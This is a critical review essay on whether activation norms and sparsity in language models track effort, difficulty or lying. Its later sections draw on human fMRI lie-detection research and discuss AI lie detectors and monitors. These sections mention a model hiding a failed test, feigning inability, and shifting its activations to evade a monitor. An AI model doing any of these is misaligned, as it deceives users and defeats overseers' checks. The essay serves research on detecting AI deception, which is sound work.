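Shrinking the largest states did more damage than shrinking random ones at every level. The same was true of the Llama models on these two benchmarks, though the effect was smaller. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, shrinking the 1% of tokens with the largest norms reduced GSM8K accuracy from 88.3% to 84.9%, while shrinking a random 1% reduced it to 86.1%. This is good evidence that states with large norms matter more to the output than typical states.

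It is weaker evidence that they matter for reasoning in particular. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. Scores of 11% and 0% suggest that the model often failed to give a readable answer at all. In one example from the paper, with 271 of 2,048 tokens shrunk at random, the model's text filled up with stray characters and words from other languages, but it still worked out that three friends had shared $120. With only 91 tokens shrunk because of their norms, its text broke down into fragments partway through restating the problem. A model in that state couldn't do simple writing tasks either. Testing the intervention on tasks that require fluent text but little reasoning would help to separate its effect on reasoning from its effect on fluency.

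The random control also doesn't match the size of the change. Shrinking a state to a tenth of its length removes 900 from a state of length 1,000 but only 180 from one of length 200. This mismatch doesn't necessarily favour the hypothesis, because normalisation removes a state's length before the next block processes it, and shrinking matters only by giving later outputs more weight. An output of length 20, at right angles to the state, turns the shrunken long state (now 100) by 11° and the shrunken short one (now 20) by 45°. By this measure, the random tokens are disturbed more, unless the model adds larger outputs to long states. A better control would turn both kinds of state by the same angle.

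The control also differed in choosing tokens separately in each layer, which probably makes the result more impressive. At a 1% rate, it would affect about 8.6% of tokens at least once over nine layers. If large norms tend to stay with the same tokens across layers, the targeted version affected fewer tokens but did more harm.

### Using the norm to improve answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried three ways of using the signal to help a model get more answers right. Two of them rely on norm peaks, meaning norms above Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the norms in the response so far.

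- **Repeating layers:** when a peak occurs, the model runs the same layer on that state again.
- **Steering:** the model stores its high-norm states and adds one that points in a similar direction to a later state.
- **Selection:** the model writes several responses, and the method picks the one with the highest score based on norms.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. AIME is a mathematics competition, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, NQ-Open contains short factual questions, and PubMedQA contains questions about medical research.

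| Benchmark | Unaltered | Repeating layers | Steering | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| NQ-Open | 28.8% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 26.8% |
| PubMedQA | 68.2% | 66.8% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

The paper's headline gains, 4.51% on average and 9.13% on challenging problems, are relative. Going from 60% to 70% is a gain of 10 percentage points but a relative gain of 16.7%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 10 points amounts to three problems, although Zhang and colleagues averaged eight runs to reduce the effect of chance. They also found gains in Phi-4 and Gemma 3 models, so the benefit is unlikely to be specific to Qwen3.

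The best evidence comes from changing what triggers the steering. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 56.7% when output entropy guided the steering, 66.7% with the norm and 65.0% with SAE features. For the smaller Llama model, the corresponding scores were 40.0%, 51.7% and 53.3%. So although the norm correlates with output entropy, it seems to identify useful places to intervene that entropy misses.

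The steering result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the method inconsistently. In the main text, the model adds a stored state when the norm reaches a new peak, which strengthens states that are already large. In the pseudocode, it does so after a run of unusually low norms, which strengthens states that have become small.

The layer-repetition experiment would benefit from a control that repeats the same number of layers at random tokens. Without one, some of the gain could come from the extra computation itself rather than from applying it at tokens where the norm peaks. But extra computation doesn't always help. Allowing up to eight repetitions reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 to 36.7%, as did lowering the threshold so that many more tokens counted as peaks.

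The losses on NQ-Open and PubMedQA also occurred in the Llama model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the methods make a model overthink questions whose answers it should simply recall. That may explain the losses from repeating layers and steering, which change how the model processes the question, but selection only chooses among finished responses. On NQ-Open, selection chose correct answers less often than the model produced them on average, so responses with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

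Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm reflects the intensity of computation, and that higher intensity helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Their results fit this explanation, but so would many other results, because any gain can count as stronger reasoning and any loss as overthinking. Testing the idea would require predicting in advance which tasks should benefit.

### Longer answers have larger totals

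The selection score in the paper's main text sums the hidden-state norms of all output tokens in the middle and late layers, so a longer response can score higher even if its individual hidden states have smaller norms.

Zhang and colleagues tested a score that corrects for length by dividing the number of norm peaks by the number of tokens. For Qwen3-4B, it did about as well as the plain sum. Both reached 66.7% on AIME 2024, and on AIME 2025 the corrected score reached 60.0% and the plain sum 62.5%. So the benefit of selection is probably not just a preference for long responses. An easy way to check would be to choose the longest response each time and compare the results.

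Response length matters more in their comparison of benchmarks. At layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the total norm per response was nearly eight times as large for AIME as for BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. In the main text, they treat such differences as signs of more intense reasoning. In an appendix, they give a more ordinary explanation, that harder problems lead to longer responses and every extra token adds to the total. Brain imaging studies have the same difficulty separating intensity from time on task.

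Measures that don't simply grow with length gave different results. Norm peaks were highest on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a harder variant, even though Qwen3-8B solves 96% of GSM8K. Peaks were also rarest on these two benchmarks. Knowledge questions produced smaller but more frequent peaks. Peak height and frequency therefore seem to depend more on the subject than on difficulty.

The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's did follow difficulty. It was highest for AIME and GPQA and lowest for GSM8K and GSM-Plus. Most of the effect of length cancels in this ratio, so it is the paper's best candidate for a sign of difficulty. But Zhang and colleagues identified it after comparing several statistics on six benchmarks that differ in format and subject as well as difficulty. A stricter test would be whether the ratio is higher for problems the model gets wrong, within one benchmark and among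 responses of similar length.

### Sparser states on harder problems

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* measures how concentrated a hidden state is rather than its magnitude. The researchers examined the last layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They told the models not to write out their reasoning, because the pattern was less stable when the models did.

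They mainly used three measures. Top-k Energy is the share of squared size in the largest entries. Effective rank treats each entry's share of the squared size, p_i = h_i² / Σh_j², as a probability and calculates how evenly these shares are spread:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i) / d,

where d is the number of entries. Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of absolute values with the L2 norm:

Hoyer sparsity = (√d − Σ|h_i| / ‖h‖) / (√d − 1).

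A sparser state has higher Top-k Energy and Hoyer sparsity but a lower effective rank.

| Measure | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of squared size in the largest entry | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Effective rank | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |

None of these depends on a vector's scale, though all of them depend on the coordinates of the residual stream.

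The first test used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, states became steadily sparser from the easiest level to the hardest, and the correlation with difficulty was stronger than 0.89 on all three measures. The relationship was much weaker on 10,000 problems from DeepMath, which have finer difficulty scores. Top-10% Energy correlated with difficulty at 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. According to the paper, the effect is noisy for single problems and clear only across a dataset.

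The same data can show a strong trend across difficulty levels and a weak one across individual problems. Suppose sparsity rises by 0.01 per level, problems at the same level vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each of five levels has 100 problems. The correlation with difficulty is then about 0.27 for single problems and 0.94 for level averages, because averaging removes most of the variation within each level. A randomly chosen problem from the hardest level will have a sparser state than one from the easiest level about 71% of the time. For neighbouring levels, this falls to 56%.

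The paper reports p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for Qwen2.5-7B on DeepMath, but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce them. That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation between problems. The effect is almost certainly real, but it is too weak to show whether a particular prompt is difficult.

The results also depend on the layer. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlations were weak and reversed, with harder problems producing slightly denser states. The researchers chose the last layer because the pattern was clearest there. That is reasonable, but their finding can't be generalized to the whole network.

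They also tried using sparsity to choose worked examples for Qwen2.5-7B, picking ones whose sparsity matched that of the new problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing method of choosing examples. That difference of seven problems out of 500 could easily be chance.

### Difficulty or unfamiliarity

The researchers made tasks harder in three other ways, and states became sparser each time. Each manipulation also changes something besides difficulty.

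For the first, they took multiple-choice questions with ten options and added five or ten more wrong ones, for instance by flipping the sign of an existing answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, states became sparser with each addition in nearly all of 14 subjects. This is the best controlled of their comparisons, since the question stays the same. But the prompt also gets longer, and the model has more answer letters to choose from. Adding absurd options instead would change the length and number of letters about as much, but make the question hardly any harder.

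In the second, they gave the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, such as a statement that an equation shows that nine expressions are equal. Top-5% Energy was about 0.06 higher than with a truthful passage. A false statement like this is also unusual text, which might affect the hidden state even without a question after it.

In the third, they placed the same question in background text of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. States in the last layers became sparser as the text got longer, while those in the middle layers hardly changed.

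A smaller experiment helps to choose between difficulty and unfamiliarity as explanations. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B different opening texts, then asked it what colour mangoes are on the inside.

| Opening text | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|
| Related: bananas are white on the inside | 0.572 |
| Irrelevant: the capital of Canada is Ottawa | 0.582 |
| False: bananas are green on the inside | 0.598 |
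| A random word, such as "Promotion" | 0.760 |

By far the sparsest states came from a question about mangoes with the stray word "Promotion" in front of it. The word makes the prompt odd, but it is hard to see how it makes the question more difficult. If longer prompts produce sparser states, length can't explain this result, because this prompt is the shortest.

The researchers favour an explanation based on familiarity, in which a model learns to represent familiar inputs with many features and falls back on a few for unfamiliar ones. To study this, they trained models from scratch on invented facts such as "Q1 P5 Q2", meaning that entity 1 has relation 5 to entity 2. Some facts followed from others by rules, as "grandparent" follows from two "parent" relations. They tested the models on facts from training, facts that followed from long rules, and facts that followed from short rules.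 The last group was the hardest, because the same question often had several valid answers. The next table gives results for the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, after 2,500 training steps.

| Facts tested | Accuracy | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 81% | 29.60% |
| From long rules | 63% | 29.75% |
| From short rules | 38% | 30.11% |

The order is as predicted, but Top-5% Energy rises by only half a point while accuracy drops by 43 percentage points. Three smaller models showed no clear pattern. Ambiguity is another possible cause, since a model with several valid answers to choose from should be uncertain even when the facts are familiar.

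Sparsity changed much more during training. Top-5% Energy rose from about 27.5% to a peak of 31.8% after about 1,300 steps, then fell to 27.8% by step 5,000, while accuracy climbed and stayed high. The researchers interpret this as two phases, in which the model first selects a few useful features and later spreads what it has learned over many. On this interpretation, activations for unfamiliar inputs would remain sparse because those inputs benefit less from the second phase.

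They offer a mathematical derivation for this account, but it adds little support because it doesn't quite match the account. The derivation relies on weight decay to explain the first phase, but they trained these models without weight decay. It also describes the average absolute value of the entries, which depends on scale, instead of Top-k Energy. Finally, it attributes the later increase in density to examples that remain hard, whereas the account requires familiar examples to become denser. Familiarity is still a plausible reading, and the mango experiment fits familiarity better than difficulty.

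### Fewer active neurons and better translations

In *Farther the Shift*, sparser states were associated with worse answers. On MATH-500, accuracy fell as Top-10% Energy (a measure of sparsity) rose, with a correlation of −0.915 in Qwen2.5-7B. Mu and colleagues reported roughly the opposite for neurons. As they added translations in more languages to the prompt, Qwen-14B activated slightly fewer neurons and translated better.

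They also varied the extra text to find out why it helped. The next table gives results for German-to-English translation. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

| Text in the prompt | BLEU | Share of active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| German sentence only | 45.5 | Baseline |
| Plus five human translations, put back into German by machine | 46.6 | Higher |
| Plus five machine translations into other languages | 44.9 | Lower |
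| Plus five human translations into other languages | 56.3 | Lowest |

The last row fits the idea that fewer active neurons mean better performance, but the middle two don't. The extra German text raised both the score and the share of active neurons, while the machine translations lowered both. The human translations came from several experts, so they contained information that the German sentence lacked. This probably explains most of the large gain in score.

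Worked examples in the prompt also reduced the share of active neurons. When Bloomz-176B judged whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 82.0% accuracy using translations, with 4.3% of neurons active. Adding five worked examples reduced the share to 3.9%, the lowest in the comparison, but accuracy fell to 81.2%. Fewer active neurons may accompany a helpful context, but they don't reliably predict which context helps most.

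### How the results fit together

Longer states during reasoning are compatible with sparser states on hard problems, even though the first suggests more activity and the second less, because a state's length and concentration can change independently.

| Hidden state | L2 norm | Sum of absolute values | Share of squared size in the largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
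| (6, 1, 1, 1) | 6.2 | 9 | 0.92 |
| (3.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 3.7 | 5.4 | 0.92 |

The second state has a larger norm than the first and is sparser. The third is as sparse as the second but has a smaller norm than the first. A hard problem could therefore produce sparser states with or without a larger norm.

Zhang and colleagues measured activations at tokens the model generated while reasoning in writing, whereas *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* measured them at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Both patterns could therefore occur in the same model on the same problem.

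Different measures of activation size could even lead to opposite conclusions about effort. On DeepMath, the average absolute value of the entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B's last hidden state fell as difficulty rose (correlation −0.38). A researcher using this measure would report that the model does less on harder problems, while one who added up norms over the whole response would report that it does much more, mainly because the response is longer.

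Moghadasi and Ghaderi's comparison of six models can't resolve this, because positive and negative activations can cancel out in their average. The remaining studies fit at least four descriptions, as the next table shows.

| Description | Longer states during written reasoning | Sparser states on harder problems | Fewer active neurons with translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | The model works harder | It drives a few features strongly | The task needs less work |
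| Focus | It concentrates on the decisive steps | It narrows down to what matters | It uses the most relevant neurons |
| Efficiency | It gets more out of each token | It manages with fewer dimensions | It does better with fewer neurons |
| Unfamiliarity | Reasoning steps were hard to learn | It lacks features for the input | The translations supply familiar wording |

Some of these labels are more natural than others, but none is absurd, and most would also have fit the opposite result. If harder problems had produced denser states, one could have said the model was making an effort by using more of its features. As Poldrack argued about "efficiency" in brain imaging, a label that fits either outcome redescribes the measurement without explaining it. "Focus" has the same problem. Mu and colleagues use it for a change that coincided with better translations, but the sparser states on MATH-500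 are just as concentrated and coincided with more mistakes.

Difficulty and unfamiliarity are the easiest pair to separate, because researchers can vary them independently. For example, copying a string of made-up syllables is easy but unfamiliar, while multiplying two six-digit numbers is hard but has a common format. Adding a familiar easy task and an unfamiliar hard one gives a two-by-two design. The model's error rate can confirm the difficulty, and the probability it assigns to the prompt can serve as a rough check on familiarity. The multiplication should produce sparser states than the copying if sparsity reflects difficulty, and less sparse states if it reflects unfamiliarity. The prompts would need to be equally long. Researchers could also record the norm in the same runs to see whether it changes with sparsity when the token and layer are the same.

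## Studies linking activation size to lying

If larger activations meant more effort, they might also indicate lying, because lying seems to take people more mental work than telling the truth. A liar has to hold back the true answer, make up another one, and remember what the listener has already heard. Psychologists call this the cognitive-load account of lying. It predicts that lies take longer than true answers, and they usually do. *Lying takes time* (2017), which combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants, found a gap of about one standard deviation even after correcting for publication bias. But the gap varied widely between studies, and the paper calls for more research on when lying takes longer.

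The gap in response time between lies and true answers also depends on how easy it is to tell the truth. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018) pooled experiments that gave both liars and truth-tellers a second mental task, and found that the extra load slightly narrowed the gap by slowing down the true answers. If liars were already working harder, the second task should have slowed them down the most.

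### Lying in a brain scanner

Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues (2002), in *Brain Activity during Simulated Deception*, used fMRI to look for signs of the mental work of lying. Each participant received an envelope containing $20 and the five of clubs, and hid the card in a pocket. Participants could keep the money if they concealed the card's identity from a computer that questioned them during the scan. The computer showed them the five of clubs and the two of hearts 16 times each, mixed in with other cards, and asked "Do you have this card?" Participants answered "No" for both cards, lying about the five of clubs and telling the truth about the two of hearts.

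Langleben and colleagues analysed scans from 18 people and found two brain clusters that were more active during the lie than during the truth. One extended from the anterior cingulate into the superior frontal gyrus, near the front of the brain's midline. The other was on the left, mostly in areas involved in movement. No region was more active during the truth. They concluded that lying involves suppressing the truth, and speculated that the activity in the second cluster reflected "additional effort" to overcome it.

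The two conditions were well matched in some respects, since people gave the same answer to both cards and saw them equally often. But people had also memorised and hidden the five of clubs, and they stood to win money by concealing it. That card could have attracted more attention and brought back more memories even if nobody had lied about it.

Two other experiments suggest that items people have memorised or chosen can produce more brain activity even when nobody is lying. Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then look at these and other items in a brain scanner, pressing a button for each one. Nobody had to lie, but the memorised items still produced more activity in prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying. Hakun and colleagues asked three people to choose a number and then showed them a series of numbers. In all three,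 the chosen number produced more prefrontal and parietal activity both when they denied having chosen it and when they just looked at it.

Selecting a response can also affect the result. In a later experiment by Langleben's group, participants pressed the button for a true answer much less often than the button for a lie. Classifiers trained on the scans distinguished individual lies from truths with 78% and 88% accuracy, but they may have been detecting how often each button was pressed.

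In 23 fMRI studies published by 2014, lying increased activity in several prefrontal and parietal areas and the insula more often than expected by chance, though no area showed this increase in nearly all of the studies. Lying on instruction therefore probably changes brain activity fairly consistently. But these areas also become active when people hold things in memory, direct their attention or suppress a habitual response. *Lying about the Valence of Affective Pictures* takes such activity as evidence that lying is effortful. This is a reverse inference, because it infers a mental process from activity in areas that have many other uses.

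Detecting lies in individuals is harder than finding an average difference. Kozel and colleagues ran a mock-crime test on people whose lies they had detected in an earlier one. The researchers identified everyone who had committed the crime, but also accused 67% of those who hadn't. If one person in a group of 101 were guilty, only one in 68 accusations would be correct. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when people made tiny finger and toe movements to disrupt the test.

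In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of people playing games in which they could gain by misleading another player, and trained a program to predict deception from the scans. The program could also predict people's behaviour in a control task that involved no deception, so much of its success came from processes other than deception. They then trained it to predict deception while doing no better than chance on the control task. This removed some of the confounding signals while keeping those related to deception.

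### Going against the default

In most of this research, people lied because a researcher told them to. In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, Greene and Paxton (2009) let people choose whether to cheat. They told 35 volunteers that the study was about predicting the future, and paid them for guessing coin flips correctly. On some trials, volunteers recorded their guess beforehand; on others, they kept it to themselves and only reported whether it had been right. Fourteen volunteers claimed to be right 84% of the time on average, which is far too often for luck. Another fourteen averaged 52%, and the remaining seven were hard to classify.

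When the cheaters reported a win, part of their prefrontal cortex was more active if they had been able to cheat. But the extra activity was stronger and more widespread when they admitted to a loss that they could have lied about. Anyone who treated prefrontal activity as a sign of lying would therefore have suspected the cheaters most when they were telling the truth. These admissions took 800 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 for a loss when cheating was impossible and 527 for a win when cheating was possible. The honest group showed no extra activity and no delay when they passed up the chance to cheat.

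The experiment can't show which individual claims were lies. If the cheaters guessed right half the time, then about 34 of every 84 wins they claimed were lies, or 40%. Including the honest wins in the average may have made the effect of lying look smaller. A direct comparison of the cheaters' wins and losses also found no difference in these regions. Greene and Paxton think the activity may reflect deciding whether to lie, whichever way the decision goes.

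A later experiment by Speer and colleagues helps to explain why telling the truth can take more control than lying. As *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* describes, they found that more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps people hold back responses, went with less cheating in frequent cheaters but more cheating in mostly honest people. *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* argues that people need extra control only when they go against their default, whether that is honesty or dishonesty.

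Practice can also make lying less demanding. Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, had 48 people press buttons marked "self" or "other" in response to names, dates and towns. In the lying condition, participants pretended their own details belonged to someone else and another person's were theirs. To stop them from just swapping the buttons, the researchers mixed in the words "SELF" and "OTHER", which always required the matching button.

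In one group of 16, lies initially took 109 milliseconds longer than true answers. After 360 practice lies, the gap was 16 milliseconds and no longer statistically significant. Telling a second group to speed up, without practice, reduced the gap from 112 to 63 milliseconds. The gap did not change significantly in a third group, who only repeated the test. Sixteen people are too few to show that practice removed the delay completely, and they practised lying about the same few facts. But an innocent person answering an unfamiliar question could easily take longer than a well-rehearsed liar.

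*When deception becomes easy* describes a study by Verschuere and colleagues in which lying was easier for people who had to lie on 75% of questions than for those who had to lie on only 25%. Brain activity seems to follow a similar pattern. An early fMRI study found that memorised lies produced less activity than spontaneous ones in every region it had linked to lying except one associated with memory retrieval. Some of the extra activity during lying in other studies may therefore come from doing something new.

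### Looking for deceptive areas in a model

The forum post *fMRI LIKE APPROACH TO AI ALIGNMENT / DECEPTIVE BEHAVIOUR* proposes a similar search inside AI systems. Researchers would first average each neuron's activation over varied tasks to get a "resting state". They would then present tasks and material involving deception, fraud or betrayal, and label the areas that deviate significantly from this average as "Deceptive Areas". Software would monitor these areas while the system is in use and report unusual activity.

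This method is more specific than adding up activations across a whole model because it accounts for where the activity occurs. It assumes that a complex system has areas devoted to deception and that the system can't deceive anyone without using them. The post acknowledges that the second assumption may be wrong.

A more immediate problem is that reading about deception is different from deceiving someone. A detector based on neurons that respond to stories of fraud might flag a model when it summarises a court case, but not when it falsely reports that its code passed every test. The examples used to find these neurons would need to include honest discussions of deception and lies about ordinary subjects.

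Testing so many neurons also makes chance findings likely, as in the brain scan of a dead salmon. In a model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, testing each neuron at the usual 5% level would flag about 23,000 of them even if none were related to deception. Models can also shift some of their activations when asked to, so a monitor that works on ordinary prompts may not work on a model that changes its activations to avoid detection.

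### How quickly a model settles on an answer

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, started from the cognitive-load account. They noted that a language model uses the same number of operations and the same amount of memory for each forward pass, or run through its layers. Many human signs of lying, such as slower responses, may therefore have no equivalent in a model. They instead studied how the model's prediction develops from layer to layer.

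The main experiment used zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave it statements to complete and instructed it either to tell the truth or to lie. For example, it might complete a statement about the capital of France with "Paris" under one instruction and "Rome" under the other. The researchers kept only the statements that the model completed correctly when told to be truthful and falsely when told to lie.

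The researchers applied the logit lens at the last token before the answer. This method uses the model's own output matrix to convert an intermediate layer's hidden state directly into next-token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They measured the entropy of these probabilities and their distance from the model's final prediction.

When the model told the truth, the probability of its chosen word rose earlier and reached a higher level than when it lied. Entropy in the middle and later layers was also lower, and the predictions approached their final form sooner. The pattern was similar in two Llama chat models, with other wordings of the instructions, and with a trained version of the logit lens. It was even clearer for statements about cities, but much weaker for a set of trivia statements that the model often got wrong even when instructed to be truthful.

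As Dombrowski and Corlouer mention, the higher entropy may arise simply because a question can have many wrong answers but only one correct one. Asked for the capital of France, a model that puts all its probability on Paris has an entropy of 0, while one that divides it equally among ten other cities has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. A model asked to name any French city would also have many possible answers, even if it were answering honestly. Uncertainty could explain the trivia result too, since the truthful predictions there were probably already less certain.

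A yes-or-no question would be a better test, because it has one true answer and one false one. If the model still settled on the false answer later than on the true one, the number of options could not explain the delay. The delay might then be a sign that the model first moves towards the truth and then away from it.

Dombrowski and Corlouer's logit-lens measurements do not support reading lies from activation size. The logit lens normally includes the model's final normalisation, so making an intermediate state ten times longer would leave all of these measurements unchanged. Dombrowski and Corlouer also describe their analysis as exploratory and did not run formal statistical tests.

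### One changed word

Azmain's undergraduate study comes closer to measuring an activation total. It uses attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at a particular output. To build one, software approximates the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are networks similar to SAEs and use a small number of active features to reproduce what a block computes. These features become the graph's nodes, and the weight of each edge shows how strongly one node directly affects another.

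Azmain gave Qwen3-4B pairs of prompts about invented facts on subjects such as colours and directions. When "incorrectly" replaced "correctly", the number of active nodes in the part of the prompt containing the instruction rose fourfold, and the outgoing edge weight there rose more than tenfold. In a summary of the thesis, Azmain writes that any difference between the two prompts "must therefore be caused by the instruction to deceive", and on this basis claims that lying takes the model a massive extra effort.

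The changed word did cause the difference, but probably for a simpler reason. A model that can answer a question will usually do so correctly with or without the word "correctly" in the prompt, so that word has little effect, while "incorrectly" has to change the answer. Edge weights measure influence, so one would expect much more weight to come from "incorrectly". The number of nodes might rise for the same reason, because attribution graphs usually leave out nodes with little influence on the output.

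Researchers could test this by changing the model's default. They could begin the prompt with several wrongly answered questions, so that the model tended to give another wrong answer. The model would then have to depart from its default when told to answer "correctly". If the prompt containing "correctly" produced the larger count, the count would be tracking departures from a default, much as prefrontal activity did in the experiment by Speer and colleagues.

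Azmain's interventions also make it hard to read the larger count as effort put into lying. Ten features, in layers 8 to 14, appeared in all seven graphs for "incorrectly" and in none for "correctly". Three of them had labels related to correctness. Suppressing these three, individually or together, made the false answer stronger. It should have made the answer weaker if the model had used them to work out the truth and then invert it. Azmain concluded that the correctness features work against the instruction to lie.

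Some of the additional activity was therefore pushing towards the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one set of features pushes towards the false answer with a strength of 12 and a second set pushes against it with a strength of 5. The total is 17, but the net push towards the false answer is 7. Removing the second set would lower the total to 12 and raise the net push to 12, so the model would lie more firmly with less activity.

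Setting any one of the ten features to zero did not restore the correct answer, but multiplying all ten by −2 did. This shows that a large enough change to the features can change the answer, but not that they normally produce the lie. Transcoder features are usually zero or positive, and multiplying them by −2 gives them values they would never take without the intervention.

Azmain's selection method can't distinguish features for deception from features for the word "incorrectly" either, because a feature that responds to this word in any context would also appear in all seven graphs for "incorrectly" and in none of the others. The "correctness" label may also be too broad, since these features were completely inactive when the prompt said "correctly". They might respond to something narrower, such as talk of mistakes.

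### The missing control

To link the extra activity to deception, the study would need a prompt that openly asks for the opposite answer, which involves the same negation but no deceit. Nobody is deceived even in the lying condition of Azmain's experiment, because whoever asks for an incorrect answer knows it will be wrong. The table shows how further prompts could separate the possibilities. Each prompt begins by telling the model that a stone is red. The counts in the table are invented.

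| Prompt | Expected answer | Negation | False answer | Misleads someone | Active nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the stone's colour correctly | Red | No | No | No | 100 |
| Give the stone's colour incorrectly | Blue | Yes | Yes | No | 400 |
| Name a colour that the stone is not | Blue | Yes | No | No | 380 |
| Max only buys blue stones. Sell him this one by telling him its colour | Blue | No | Yes | Yes | 120 |

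With these counts, negation would account for almost all of the fourfold difference, since the count would be 380 when the model gives a true answer and only 120 when it cheats a customer. If the last two counts were swapped, giving a false answer would be the better explanation, because both high counts would then come from false answers, and the second prompt misleads nobody. Only a count for the last prompt well above the other three would point to deception. The prompts would also need to be the same length, with many different wordings for each condition so that the result didn't depend on any single word.

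A closer comparison would keep the word "incorrectly" in both prompts and change only what the listener knows. In one version, Max is looking at the stone while the model gives the wrong colour as part of a game. In the other, Max is about to buy the stone over the telephone. The model gives the same false answer in both, but it deceives Max only in the second.

### Error, instruction, role-play and strategy

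"Lying" can mean several things when a model produces a false statement. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, distinguish hallucinations, which are unintentional falsehoods, from lies, which a model tells knowingly. *How to Catch an AI Liar* counts a false statement as a lie only if the model has an incentive to say something false and demonstrably "knows" the truth. Dombrowski and Corlouer require only that the model can give the correct answer when told to be truthful. The next table separates four cases.

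| Case | Example | Can give the right answer when asked neutrally | Aims to mislead someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The model learned the wrong date for a treaty | No | No |
| Instructed falsehood | A user asks for a wrong date | Yes | No |
| Role-play | The model plays a dishonest historian in a user's story | Yes | Only a character in the story |
| Strategic deception | The model hides a failed test so that a user will accept its work | Yes | Yes |

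Azmain studied instructed falsehoods, as did Dombrowski and Corlouer. Strategic deception, the main concern for safety, could look quite different inside a model. It might not involve an explicit negation, and there may be no instruction to lie to remove for comparison. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* tries to study deception that a model begins on its own in response to harmless prompts, because inducing deception with a hidden objective may not reflect how people normally use models.

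It is also hard to tell which case a particular answer belongs to. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, first asked models questions neutrally to find out what they believed. They then applied pressure, for example by giving a model the role of a company spokesperson, and looked for answers that contradicted the earlier ones. When GPT-5 reviewed these candidate lies with full information about each one, roughly a quarter of the labels changed.

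Even a clear contradiction may not be a lie. A model playing a spokesperson might represent what the character would say without treating it as its own claim. Hopkins and colleagues also discuss an argument by Smith and colleagues (2025) that some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a model might similarly agree with a user's mistake. There is little reason to expect one activation total to rise in all these cases and stay low for honest mistakes.

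### Detectors trained to recognise lies

Unlike a measure of total activation size, a detector trained on examples of lies can weight some parts of a model's activity more than others. This should help if lying depends on particular parts of the network, and Huan and colleagues found some evidence that it does. According to the project page for *Can LLMs Lie?*, information about the question's subject moves to the formatting tokens between the question and the answer at around layer 10, then to the last token before the answer at around layer 13. Blocking the first step made the model much worse at lying. If a few connections at a few tokens matter this much, a total over the whole network could easily miss them.

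Trained detectors also have difficulties. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including flattery, role-play and pretending to be unable to do a task, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. These detectors use the model's full processing of the text, but their output is an ordinary answer rather than a reading taken directly from a hidden state.

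Hopkins and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but only to 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked well on another, while detectors trained on other lies hardly recognised feigned inability. The researchers think the detectors learned the surface features of each setting. They report that Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, had also found that detectors fail to generalise across types of lie.

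These scores give a standard for judging activation totals. If totals for lies and truths both follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 requires the average for lies to be about one standard deviation higher than the average for truths, and an AUROC of 0.95 requires it to be about 2.3 standard deviations higher. Converting Azmain's fourfold difference into an AUROC would require knowing how much the counts vary between prompts, and seven pairs would be too few for a reliable estimate. Researchers could calculate the AUROC for a norm or a node count on the examples that Hopkins and colleagues have released, using any model whose activations they can record.

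The trained detectors' failure is some evidence against a simple signal shared by all lies, since training on half of the lie types should have helped a detector find one. It is weaker evidence about the norm, because normalisation largely removes a hidden state's length before the model's layers process it. The norm might therefore contain information that these detectors could not easily use, though nobody has shown that it does.

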